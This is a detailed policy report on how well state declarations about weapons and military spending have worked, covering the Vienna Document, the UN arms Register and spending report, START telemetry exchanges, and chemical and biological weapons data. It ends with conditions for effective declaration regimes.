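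The argument about targeting has some basis. Western governments do share intelligence with Ukraine, and a list of Russian brigades with their locations and equipment would have some military use, even though satellites can find most barracks. Ukraine presumably withheld its own data for the same reason, since its submission would have gone to Russia, which was firing missiles at Ukrainian bases. Each submission is meant for all 57 participating governments, and the Vienna Document has no separate rules for participating states at war with each other.

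### Who still takes part

Russia's own complaints show that the exchange continues and that some of it still reaches Moscow. Kravchenko objected that the United States, Britain and Germany had sent their evaluation quotas late, which confirms that they sent them. Most of the 57 states are not on his list of complaints.

Some states have restricted what they share. In its later statement, Russia said that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly refuse to invite it to the visits and demonstrations that the document requires. It also said that Czechia, Poland and Ukraine regularly mark their submissions as not for distribution to every participating state. This keeps the data from Russia, but it also means that the exchange is among friendly governments rather than rivals.

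The German Federal Foreign Office reported in December 2025 that states elsewhere in the OSCE area were still carrying out many visits and other measures, some under bilateral agreements. These governments continue to train inspectors and compile data, so the system would not have to start from nothing if Russia returned.

Belarus, Russia's closest ally, has kept up some contact. It invited every OSCE state to observe the Zapad-2025 exercise in September 2025, and representatives of 23 countries, including NATO member Hungary, watched the part held in Belarus, according to a Russian-language statement at the OSCE. The hosts decided what to show them.

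The exchange has lasted best among states that have little reason to fear an attack from one another. Participation has suffered in other states besides Russia and Ukraine. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought wars in 2020 and 2023, carry out the document only to a limited extent, according to the German government. The U.S. State Department's April compliance report (2025) includes entries under the Vienna Document on Armenia, Russia and Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan had fought border clashes with Tajikistan in 2021 and 2022.

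## Why did reporting to the United Nations shrink?

Most of the governments that stopped reporting to the United Nations gave no reason, unlike Russia, which explained its decision when it left the Vienna Document exchange during a war. The number of states reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms fell from 126 in 2001 to 41 in 2021. The number reporting to the UN Report on Military Expenditures fell from 81 in 2002 to about half that. Both have since partly recovered. The decline is odd because the UN asks for much less than the Vienna Document or the START treaties did, and many of the governments that don't report to it publish the same information at home.

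### What the Register asks for

The Register was a response to the Gulf War. Iraq, which invaded Kuwait in August 1990, had bought most of its tanks, aircraft and artillery abroad, from suppliers that included the Soviet Union, France and China. No official public record of their combined sales existed. Japan and the members of the European Community proposed that the UN keep such a record, and the General Assembly created the Register in December 1991 through resolution 46/36 L. Its supporters hoped it would help governments notice the next excessive arms build-up earlier.

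The seven categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Armed drones now count as combat aircraft or attack helicopters, according to UNODA. For each category, a government reports the number of items and the country that sent or received them. It can also report small arms and light weapons, such as rifles and machine guns, under an option that diplomats call "seven plus one".

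The General Assembly asks for data on arms transfers more firmly than it asks for data on holdings. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), a letter to all UN members, quotes the latest resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution calls on every member to report its imports and exports by 31 May each year, and to send a "nil report" if it had none. It asks only members "in a position to do so" to report their holdings and their purchases from domestic factories, and describes this reporting as voluntary.

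Of the 69 states that reported in 2024, only 15 included their holdings and five their domestic purchases, both of which are optional. Information on small arms is also optional, yet 56 states supplied it. Many of them already had the figures because the Arms Trade Treaty obliges its parties to report transfers of small arms.

### Matching an export with an import

An exporter's report can be checked against the importer's only if both governments report. In 2024, governments listed exports of major weapons in 35 reports and imports in 32. Only seven reports of any kind came from the UN's Asia-Pacific group, which includes India, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, four of the world's five largest arms importers in 2020–2024. Most sales to that region therefore appear only in the exporter's report, or not at all.

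The Register still records a sale if only the exporter or the importer reports it, so it loses less information when a small importer stops reporting than the falling numbers suggest. It loses more when a large exporter doesn't report. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps its own databases on arms sales and military spending, found that nine of the ten largest exporters had reported on transfers made in 2021. The exception was the United States, by far the largest exporter.

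A sale can also look legitimate on paper when the named buyer is not the real one. Ukraine reported to the Register that it had sold T-72 tanks to Kenya. In September 2008 Somali pirates seized the *Faina*, a ship carrying 33 more of these tanks to the Kenyan port of Mombasa, and the Kenyan government said they were for its own army. American diplomatic cables that leaked two years later showed that the tanks were for the government of Southern Sudan. If Kenya had filed a report matching Ukraine's, the false entry would have looked more reliable.

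### Why holdings stayed optional

Because the Register covers transfers, it reveals more about countries that import their weapons than about countries that build their own. Developing countries complained about this in 1991, and the General Assembly arranged for an expert group to consider in 1994 whether to extend the Register to holdings and domestic purchases. Neither that group nor its successors could agree to give these the same status as transfers.

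The groups decide by consensus, and their reports do not name the members who objected, so it is hard to tell who blocked the change. In public, states disagreed partly over how far to extend the Register. Egypt and other Arab states wanted it to cover holdings, domestic production and weapons of mass destruction, with Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons in mind. Western governments were generally willing to include conventional holdings but refused to add nuclear weapons. Most Arab states then stayed out of a system they considered one-sided.

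Some governments still resist any extension of the Register. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, one delegation supported the Register but said it was sceptical about widening its scope. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegation said others had used the Register for purposes outside its remit, including to identify the parameters of arms embargoes.

States are probably also reluctant to report because Register reports are public. European armies already count their major weapons for the Vienna Document, yet only 15 UN members worldwide reported their holdings to the Register in 2024.

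### The spending report and its forms

The General Assembly created the spending report in December 1980 through resolution 35/142 B, "Reduction of military budgets". The Soviet Union had proposed in 1973 that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent. A government could meet such a target on paper by moving costs to another ministry, so negotiators would have needed a common definition of military spending and comparable figures. The report was meant to provide them.

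States never made the agreed cuts in military budgets. The Soviet Union published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles until May 1989, when Gorbachev revealed that the true figure was 77 billion. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2024) shows that the UN still handles the reports under an agenda item called "Reduction of military budgets". Officials now say the reports are meant to build confidence between states.

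Governments can choose from four forms. The standardized form is a large grid, with rows for types of cost, such as pensions, fuel and armoured vehicles, and columns for the army, navy, air force and other organisations. The simplified form, introduced in 2002, has five broad types of cost. A third form covers only total spending, and the fourth is a nil report for states without armed forces.

Governments give very different amounts of detail on the standardized form. For 2023, Australia put all 12.6 billion Australian dollars of its procurement under "Other" and left the rows for aircraft, ships, missiles and armoured vehicles empty, although it publishes detailed defence budgets at home. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, reported 498 million Belarusian roubles for aircraft and engines, about 43 percent of its procurement.

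There is also no universally accepted definition of military spending or method of accounting for it, according to *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military*, a SIPRI handbook for the officials who complete the forms (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022). The handbook tells officials to use their own national definitions, because getting states to take part has priority over making their figures comparable. Many governments have not closed their accounts by the 30 April deadline, so some report what they planned to spend. Letting states use their own definitions is a sensible way to revive the system, but negotiators could not base a 10 percent cut on the results.

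### How participation changed

The table gives the number of reports by the year governments sent them. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from UNODA's yearbook, its letter about the Register, and its letter about military spending, *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

| Year | Register | Spending report |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 126 (2001) | 81 (2002) |
| 2012 | 72 | About 48 |
| 2021 | 41 | 43 |
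| 2022 | 62 | 45 |
| 2023 | 74 | 64 |
| 2024 | 71 | 58 |
| 2025 | 75 | 66 |

The totals depend on the date of the count, because governments often report late. SIPRI counted 56 Register reports for 2022, while UNODA later gave 62. The low of 41 in 2021 is also a SIPRI figure, so part of the jump the following year may come from the change of source. These differences do not change the broad pattern. In 2025, participation was about 40 percent below its peak for the Register and about 19 percent below its peak for the spending report. Participation in the spending report has never reached half of the UN's members.

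### Who reports

Participation varies greatly by region. The yearbook gives these figures for 2024:

| UN regional group | Register | Spending report |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 15 | 17 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 9 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 21 |
| Total | 69 | 57 |

Most governments in the African and Asia-Pacific groups, which each have more than 50 members, sent neither report. The Western group has fewer than 30 members but supplied more than a third of the reports in each system.

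The largest arms exporters, including Russia and China, have mostly reported their transfers. Reporting on military spending has been poorer. The Secretary-General's July 2024 list of reporting states contained 54 countries. Of that year's five largest military spenders, it included the United States and Germany but not China, Russia or India. France and Japan were also on the list, but the United Kingdom was not.

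Spending figures are most useful as a confidence-building measure when rivals can compare them, which was rarely possible in July 2024. Pakistan had reported only a single total, and India had reported nothing. Armenia, Türkiye and South Korea had reported, but their respective rivals Azerbaijan, Greece and North Korea had not. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had reported. Israel and Lebanon were an exception because both had, though Israel gave only a total.

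### Governments that publish at home

Secrecy is a poor explanation for why so few governments report their military spending to the UN, because many of those that don't report still publish their budgets at home. Of the 168 states whose military spending SIPRI estimated for 2021, 152 published their military budgets in official sources. Only 43 governments had reported to the UN for 2020. Even if all 43 were among the 152, more than 100 governments were publishing their budgets without reporting to the UN.

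The gap between what governments publish at home and what they report to the UN is widest in Africa. Nan Tian, a SIPRI researcher, told DW in *More transparency in sub-Saharan military spending* that 45 of the 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had published their military spending domestically. Yet no African state reported to the UN in 2016, according to SIPRI, and none did in 2024. Hiding the figures from neighbours cannot be the reason, because neighbours can look them up on a finance ministry's website.

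A joint assessment by the United Nations and SIPRI reached a similar view in 2010. Many governments gave their budgets to SIPRI or to international financial institutions, so the assessment concluded that political sensitivity was perhaps not the main reason they did not report to the UN. It suggested instead that governments doubted that reporting was useful, found some categories irrelevant or lacked the staff.

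This evidence is limited because a published budget may omit money from oil revenues or secret funds, and the standardized form has rows for items, such as missiles and nuclear warheads, that a government may not want to fill in. But the UN accepts a single total, so a government that has already published one can report it without revealing anything new. Secrecy remains a plausible explanation for the 16 states that published no budget, and it may well have kept the Soviet Union from reporting in the 1980s.

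### How much the paperwork matters

Governments often blame the workload. The arms trade specialist Natalie Goldring told Inter Press Service that UN members regularly complain of "reporting fatigue", since several treaties and organisations call for similar information. The standardized spending form deters some governments. Wezeman and colleagues compared it with the budgets of nearly 150 countries and found that its categories did not match the ones those governments used. No state completed it in full detail in 2020 or 2021.

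Simpler forms have helped at times. The number of states reporting their military spending peaked at 81 in 2002, the year the simplified form appeared, and the response rate averaged 40 percent from 2002 to 2008. SIPRI attributes that higher rate mainly to the new form and to UNODA's efforts, supported by some governments, to promote the system. But the rate fell to 30 percent in 2009 and 25 percent in 2012, while the simplified form was still available.

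The single-figure form, which a UN expert group recommended in 2017, is an even better test of whether the work of reporting deterred governments, because an official could complete it in minutes. If filling in the grid had been the main obstacle, many governments that did not report should have used this form instead. In 2024 only four states used it, while 26 chose the simplified form and 23 the standardized one.

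In 2022 SIPRI went further and used figures from public budgets to fill in example forms for most of the states that had not reported for 2019 and 2020. SIPRI (2022) did not intend these to replace official submissions, but an official could have checked the example, made any corrections and sent it in. The number of spending reports rose from 45 in 2022 to 64 in 2023, which suggests that the help made a difference to some governments. But African states sent one report in 2023 and none in 2024.

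Europe's record also counts against the paperwork explanation. According to SIPRI's September 2014 count, the share of European states sending a spending report fell from 81 percent in 2013 to 58 percent in 2014. Late reports could have accounted for some of the fall, but the rate was still only 56 percent in 2015. These states have well-staffed defence ministries, and most already prepare an annual budget report for the OSCE. The UN accepts reports in formats designed for other organisations, so most of them could have sent it their OSCE report.

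For the Register, removing the extra work has had a clearer effect. A party to the Arms Trade Treaty can now tick a box on its annual report to have it passed to UNODA as a Register report. Figures from the treaty's secretariat, as of 23 August 2026, show how many do so. The last column is the Register's total minus the reports passed on this way.

| Year of the transfers | Treaty reports | Passed on to UNODA | Register reports | Remaining Register reports |
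|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 31 | 65 | 34 |
| 2022 | 80 | 35 | 79 | 44 |
| 2023 | 81 | 41 | 72 | 31 |
| 2024 | 78 | 41 | 76 | 35 |
| 2025 | 70 | 41 | 72 | 31 |

The Register received seven more reports for 2025 than for 2021, while the number passed on from the treaty rose by ten. Some governments that ticked the box would have reported anyway, so those ten were not necessarily all additional reports. But the number of reports from outside this route has not grown. The Register now depends on this separate treaty for more than half of its reports, and reports under the treaty have fallen from 81 to 70.

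### China's break over Taiwan

Political disputes have kept some important states from reporting. China took part in the Register from the beginning but stopped in 1998, in protest at the United States listing its arms sales to Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, and the UN has treated Beijing as China's only representative since 1971. Because the Register records transfers between states, Beijing thought an entry for Taiwan implied that Taiwan was a state, and it stopped reporting rather than accept the entry.

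China resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing its arms sales to Taiwan. The Register again included one of the world's largest arms exporters, but it left out some of the transfers most likely to contribute to a war in East Asia. Other governments could not detect the omission by comparing reports, because Taiwan is not a UN member and does not submit one.

The dispute explains China's absence for almost a decade, but not the general decline. Participation in the Register peaked in 2001, while China was absent, and fell later in the decade, as China was returning. China also began reporting its military spending to the UN in 2007, although it was missing from the list in July 2024 without any comparable public dispute.

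Many Arab states have refused to take part for a similar political reason, and their refusal has lasted much longer. They too were already dissatisfied in the 1990s. Such disputes help explain why neither system came close to including every UN member, but governments in Latin America and southern Africa had no obvious stake in them.

### Reports that nobody needs

No government has ever faced a penalty for failing to report to either system. This was as true when 126 states reported as when 41 did, so the lack of a penalty cannot by itself have caused the decline. But it did allow governments to stop without giving a reason or expecting a reaction. The Arms Trade Treaty shows how little a legal duty changes this if nobody enforces it. The treaty had 116 parties at the end of 2024, and its secretariat counted 70 reports for 2025, so only about 60 percent of the parties had done what the treaty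 requires. That is still better than the Register's 39 percent of UN members in 2025, though states that join an arms trade treaty are probably more willing to report anyway.

Better public sources have reduced the value of the UN figures, particularly on spending. The Secretary-General's 2024 report uses SIPRI's figure of $2.44 trillion for world military spending in 2023, because the 54 reports in the document left out several of the largest military powers. A foreign ministry can also look up a neighbour's spending in SIPRI's data, or download the neighbour's budget.

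National budgets have become much easier to find online since 2002. Each government that publishes its budget makes the UN report less necessary, and its officials may reasonably feel that they have already been open about their spending. The availability of SIPRI's estimates does not explain the timing of the decline, because SIPRI was publishing them long before participation peaked.

The reports' main weakness is that governments do not use them to make or check any agreement. Under New START, American analysts needed Russia's updates to judge whether Russia was within the limits, and would have complained within days if one had not arrived. The UN spending report lost its intended use when the plan for agreed budget cuts failed. The Register was meant to reveal dangerous build-ups, but it has no thresholds for identifying them and no procedure that obliges anyone to discuss them. The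 United Nations (2025) published 157 pages of Register reports in July 2025, and no government had to respond to any of them.

A government that has spare staff and generally wants to support the UN will still report, which fits the high numbers from Western Europe. Elsewhere, participation depends on someone persuading the right official to spend time on a form that no neighbouring country is waiting for. This would explain why promotion and easier forms increased reporting only temporarily after 2002. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of reporting, since few governments have stated their reasons. The General Assembly now encourages governments to tell the Secretary-General why they do not report, but those that ignore the form may well not respond to this request either.

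### What the expert groups changed

Every few years the General Assembly convenes experts appointed by governments to review each system. They have mainly tried to make reporting easier or bring the categories up to date. A state that expects to trade no major weapons can now file a "rolling" nil report that stays valid for three years. The 2019 group on the Register recommended giving states the option to report small arms alongside the seven categories. The 2022 group led to an informal "group of friends", made up of governments that help UNODA revive the Register.

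UNODA has tried to make reporting easier. In February 2024 it opened a new online tool for reporting military spending, and 70 percent of the states that had reported by July used it. That spring it also held training workshops, one with SIPRI on the spending report, which drew more than 60 participants, and one with the UN's disarmament research institute on the Register, which drew more than 50. Participation in both systems still fell in 2024, then rose in 2025 to 75 states for the Register and 66 for the spending report. The training may have taken a year to have an effect, but participation has also changed by this much in years without workshops.

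The latest expert group on the Register was due to hold its last session in May 2025. In December the General Assembly adopted the group's recommended changes to the Register's scope, but reporting on holdings and domestic purchases remained voluntary. The first reports after that decision were due on 31 May 2026. By 23 August the Register had received 72, compared with 76 for the previous year, though states had had twelve more months to submit the earlier reports.

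## Did declarations ever reach research programmes and stored warheads?

In these exchanges, governments mostly declared weapons that were already in service and hard to hide, such as missiles in silos and tanks in barracks. They declared far less about nuclear warheads in storage or weapons still in development. The main exception was missile testing under START I, when Washington and Moscow gave each other recordings of almost every test flight of a long-range missile, including flights of new types.

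### Missile test data

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground, and a rival with suitable receivers can pick up the signal. According to Woolf, telemetry shows how long the missile's fuel burned and how many times it manoeuvred to release a warhead. It also helps analysts work out the missile's throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads, guidance system and other equipment at its front end.

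Suppose a missile's last stage produces 100,000 newtons of thrust, and the missile's sensors record an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration gives a mass of 5,000 kilograms. If the empty stage has a mass of 1,000 kilograms, the throw-weight is 4,000 kilograms. A missile with a larger throw-weight can carry more warheads, or heavier ones.

SALT II restricted changes to missiles as well as their number, so each side needed some of the other's test data. The treaty banned the deliberate denial of telemetry when this would impede verification. But it did not list the measurements that verification required, so the government conducting a test decided what it could encrypt. A rival that objected could not show what an encrypted channel contained, and naming the missing measurements would have revealed which ones it could normally intercept.

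START I removed this discretion. With limited exceptions, a government had to broadcast all the measurements from every test flight. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule for later recovery. It also had to give the other side tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them. Under the rules in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, the receiving side could not publish any of this without agreement.

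The United States needed the data because START I limited throw-weight and assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. If a missile had released eight dummy warheads in a test, Moscow could not credibly declare that it carried four. The exchange also gave Washington information about weapons before they entered service. Woolf notes that the United States learned a good deal about two new missiles Russia was developing, even though they did not count under START I, because Russia tested them while the treaty was in force.

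Russia strongly resisted a similar rule in the New START talks. It was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so the rule would have made Russia reveal much more. The two sides settled on exchanging data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each.

Under New START's *Annex on Telemetric Information*, the government conducting a missile launch decided whether to share its telemetry. If it chose to share, it had to leave the signal unencrypted. It could conceal the telemetry from its other launches by any method. Russia could therefore share telemetry from a test of a familiar missile and encrypt it for a test of a new one. Neither side shared data that originated in the reentry vehicles, even for launches it chose to share.

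Under the annex, the side receiving a recording could buy the playback equipment, send up to 14 people for training in its use, and complain if the recording was incomplete. But the two sides exchanged few recordings. For 2012, each country agreed to share data from a single launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*.

The United States could accept the narrower exchange because New START did not limit throw-weight and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Defence secretary Robert Gates said in 2010 that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify the treaty. But American intelligence agencies had found the START I exchange useful, so the change meant the United States would learn less about new Russian missiles, though it could still check the treaty's limits.

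Even the small exchange of telemetry has ended. The U.S. State Department lists telemetry among the obligations Russia failed to meet after it suspended New START in 2023. Inside Defense reported that the United States stopped providing its own telemetry that June.

### Weapons in development and warheads in storage

Except for rules on test flights, the START treaties barely covered a weapon until it was nearly ready for use. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a missile became subject to that treaty when it left the factory, a silo when its door was installed and closed, and a bomber when its airframe left the building where it was assembled. Neither side had to declare designs or laboratory work.

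To be covered, a new weapon also had to fit one of the treaty's definitions. Russia's Avangard, a manoeuvring glider that carries a nuclear warhead, was covered because an ICBM launches it. Russia showed it to American inspectors in November 2019, a month before putting it into service. Russia did not have to declare its nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, or its nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, because they were neither ballistic missiles nor bombers.

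According to the Arms Control Association, neither START I nor New START tracked or limited warheads once crews had taken them off their missiles. The gap was especially wide for bombers. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons, so an air force with 50 bombers would have added only 50 to the declared total but could have had 800 to 1,000 weapons in nearby bunkers. Neither treaty covered short-range nuclear weapons.

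The two governments tried several times to go further. In May 1995 they promised to make nuclear reductions more transparent and harder to reverse. In March 1997 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that a third START treaty should include openness about warhead stocks and the destruction of warheads. But negotiations were to begin only once START II took effect, and it never did.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited warheads directly, to 2,200 deployed on long-range weapons. It contained no agreed definition of a deployed warhead and no means of checking, so each side declared the warheads it thought should count. Russia left out stored bomber weapons.

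When the United States signed New START, it wanted the next treaty to cover short-range and stored warheads, but no such treaty followed. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for a year if the United States did the same. The Trump administration wanted to verify the freeze, Russia rejected extra conditions, and Trump left office without a deal. In February 2026 his second administration was again asking for a treaty on all Russian warheads.

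These attempts failed partly because of politics, but stored warheads are also much harder to check than missiles. A warhead is small enough to keep in almost any bunker, where a satellite cannot see it. Inspectors would have to tell a real warhead from a dummy without learning its design, a task New START never required. Russia also has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, by American estimates, so it would have more to reveal.

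### The Soviet chemical stockpile

In September 1989 the American secretary of state, James Baker, and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on chemical weapons at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The two countries agreed to exchange data on their stocks and facilities to prepare for a worldwide ban. A US fact sheet, the *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), describes two phases. In the first, which ended in February 1991, the two sides exchanged general data and visited sites that the host had chosen. In the second, in 1994, they exchanged more detailed data, and each could inspect five sites that the other had declared.

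The U.S. government's *Phase I Data Pertaining to the Memorandum of Understanding*, a declassified draft of the American declaration, names the agents in the stockpile, including sarin, VX and mustard. It also gives the coordinates of many storage sites to the nearest second, or about 30 metres. The stockpile figures that Washington prepared for Moscow are still blacked out in the public version.

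The draft lists research stocks separately, but only those above one metric ton. It includes two, of about 1.4 and 3.5 tons, both at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. A laboratory that had made a few kilograms of a new agent would not have appeared in the list.

Estimates of the Soviet stockpile varied widely. The table draws on Leitenberg's *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors (GAO 1994), and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Chemical Overview*.

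| Source of the figure | Date | Tons of chemical agent |
|---|---|---|
| American estimates | 1960s to mid-1980s | About 400,000 |
| British estimates | 1960s to mid-1980s | About 300,000 |
| Soviet public statement | December 1987 | No more than 50,000 |
| Soviet declaration | December 1989 | 40,000 |
| Russian declaration | October 1993 | 40,000 |
| Soviet chemical weapons scientists and American intelligence | 1990s | 50,000 to 70,000 |

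One explanation for the drop is that early Western estimates were far too high, like the first American estimate, in 1990, of missing Soviet conventional weapons. Another is that Moscow got rid of much of the stockpile before declaring it. Leitenberg writes that Gorbachev reportedly ordered officials in 1987 to gather the weapons at seven sites and bury or dump enough to bring the total closer to the American total. Lev Fyodorov, a Russian chemist, claimed that the true stock was about ten times what was declared and that the rest lay buried at several hundred places. If he was right, the declaration was badly incomplete even for old weapons.

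American officials had other doubts. The CIA believed that Russia had left out some munitions, agents and facilities, and that some sites declared in the first phase were missing from the second even though they could still operate. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1997) is milder, finding that Russia had met its obligation to take part in the second phase but that questions about its data remained.

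Russia announced in September 2017 that it had finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. International inspectors monitored the destruction, so it is good evidence that the declared weapons existed, but it cannot show that Russia had no others.

### Novichok

In May 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a secret programme, code-named Foliant, to develop a new generation of nerve agents. Chemists made the first of these agents, which became known as Novichok ("newcomer"), the following year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as five to ten times as toxic as VX. In 1983 a second decree ordered binary versions, which combine two less dangerous chemicals shortly before use. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union wanted components that resembled ordinary industrial chemicals so that it could evade inspections under a future treaty.

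The Novichok programme continued while Gorbachev was opening up the older stockpile. In 1986 the Soviet Union built a pilot plant for Novichok agents at Nukus in Uzbekistan. In October 1987 it invited 110 experts from 45 countries to its chemical weapons centre at Shikhany. It showed them shells, rockets and a missile warhead, but not Novichok. In April 1991 Gorbachev secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to three men for developing the agents. One of them, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, later ran the Russian committee responsible for chemical and biological disarmament. Yeltsin dismissed him in April 1994, as the second exchange of data under the Wyoming memorandum was starting.

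Foreign governments learned about Novichok from people who had worked on it. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the main research institute, revealed the programme in a Russian newspaper in the autumn of 1991. In September 1992 he and Fyodorov wrote that testing and production were continuing. By then negotiators had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, including its lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor, and Leitenberg says nobody wanted to reopen the talks to add Novichok. The convention's members did not add Novichok agents to the lists until 2019.

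The convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, so Novichok was illegal as a weapon even though it was left off the lists. But the convention lets states keep up to one ton of listed agents, such as nerve agents, for permitted purposes, including research on protection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) accepted that an exception of this kind was probably unavoidable but warned that it made monitoring harder. Inspectors may not be able to tell whether a small research stock is for defence or for developing a weapon.

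Leitenberg writes that Russia admitted the Novichok work to American officials in 1994 but called it legitimate, and has never declared the agents under the convention. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, the British government said that Russia had made and stockpiled small quantities of Novichok agents within the previous decade. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the United States had formally found Russia in breach of the convention over the attack. Russia denies the charges, and its Foreign Ministry has responded to American compliance reports by criticising the United States' own record on chemical weapons.

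If American intelligence estimated the stockpile correctly, Russia declared between 57 and 80 percent of it but none of its Novichok agents. The United States therefore could not judge Russia's openness about new weapons from its openness about old ones. This one case shows that a country can declare most of its stocks while hiding a research programme, though not how often this happens. This is a reason for caution about any count of AI chips or data centres, because much of the sensitive work on AI is research.

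### The biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Its members have agreed to exchange yearly forms as a confidence-building measure, and since 1991 one form has specifically covered past offensive and defensive research.

The Soviet Union had a great deal to report. Leitenberg dates its decision to renew its biological weapons programme to 1972, the year it signed the convention. The West learned much of what it knew from two defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of an institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a secret programme under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

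Russia acknowledged in its 1992 form that there had been an offensive programme. But the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called the form "incomplete and misleading in certain areas" and found no new information in the forms for the next three years. It thought Yeltsin was committed to resolving the matter but that "old hands" were still involved in the talks and in what Russia called its defensive programme. It also said some former weapons facilities might still be able to produce biological agents. Russia, in turn, questioned American compliance in 1995. Some of Alibek's claims about the size of the Soviet stocks remain in dispute.

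The form asked about research, but a government could hide a programme by leaving it out. Other governments had no declared stockpile to count and no right to visit the laboratories. Some states, including Iran and Libya, did not return the forms.

Inspectors could not always make up for a false declaration. After the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept UN inspectors with much wider powers than those under any START treaty. It did not acknowledge an offensive biological programme until July 1995, but still denied having put any agents into weapons. After General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan that August, Iraq disclosed much more about the programme, including how it had put biological agents into weapons. The American agency's account lists 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with them.

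Iraq said it had ordered the destruction of all these weapons in 1991, but it had made so many false declarations that Washington did not believe this one. The American agency thought Iraq might still have some. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no biological weapons stockpile and concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s.

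## Which conditions made declaration work?

Many of these exchanges succeeded in one respect and failed in another, so it is better to judge separately whether the states that matter take part, whether their declarations are accurate, whether other governments can use the declarations, and whether the exchange survives a crisis.

| Exchange | Participation | Accuracy | Usefulness | Survival in a crisis |
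|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Both parties | Good for listed missiles; SS-23s in allied hands missing | High | No serious test before the missiles were gone in 1991 |
| START I | All parties, to 2009 | Good enough for Washington to trust its missile counts | High | No test as severe as Ukraine |
| New START | Both parties, to 2023 | Good, as far as inspectors could tell | High | Lasted a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine |
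| CFE Treaty | All parties, to 2007 | First Soviet total probably within 4 percent; some units wrongly exempted | High | Failed |
| Vienna Document | Most of 57 states | Hard to judge from so few visits | Moderate | Failed between Russia and its opponents |
| UN Register | 126 states in 2001, 75 in 2025 | Uneven; often only one side reports | Low | China left for almost a decade over Taiwan |
| UN spending report | 81 states in 2002, 66 in 2025 | Definitions differ | Low | Rivals seldom both report |
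| Wyoming chemical exchange | Both parties | 57 to 80 percent of the Soviet stock, by American estimates; no Novichok | Moderate | No serious test |
| Biological weapons forms | Incomplete | Misleading in the Russian case | Low | No serious test |

### Seven conditions

The exchanges that did well covered items that officials could count, and the counts stayed valid until the next update. Missile counts stay valid because states build missiles slowly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Soviet Union produced dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia added fewer than ten a year under New START. At Russia's rate, a six-month-old list would omit about five new missiles.

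Other governments must also be able to check the count with satellites, inspectors or a trading partner's records. And revealing the items must do little military harm, or the state will refuse to declare them or lie.

The two sides' disclosures should be comparable, so that neither reveals much more than it learns. Russia wanted New START to drop most of START I's special restrictions on mobile missiles partly because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, they affected only Russian forces. The data should also serve some purpose, such as checking a limit or warning of an attack. Governments are more willing to share data if they can limit who sees it. The exchange also needs some protection from other disputes, so that a quarrel over trade or territory does not end it.

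The seven conditions are that the items are countable, checkable and safe to reveal, and that the exchange is reciprocal, useful, restricted in audience and insulated. These conditions can conflict, because an inspector who sees enough to check a count may also see things that are not safe to reveal. Political scientists have built a theory of arms control around this problem.

### Enough information, but not too much

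Two rivals in an arms race could usually keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to build less. Such agreements are uncommon, and the standard explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could remove this fear by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they liked, but that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy in a war.

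Monitoring under an agreement must therefore reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that it seriously weakens the state under inspection. Coe and Vaynman also count voluntary reports as monitoring, since a rival may draw conclusions from them that the sender did not intend.

In their model, state A watches state B. In each period B can secretly try to build a new weapon, at a cost of *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability *τ*. An agreement can work without inspections if

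*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

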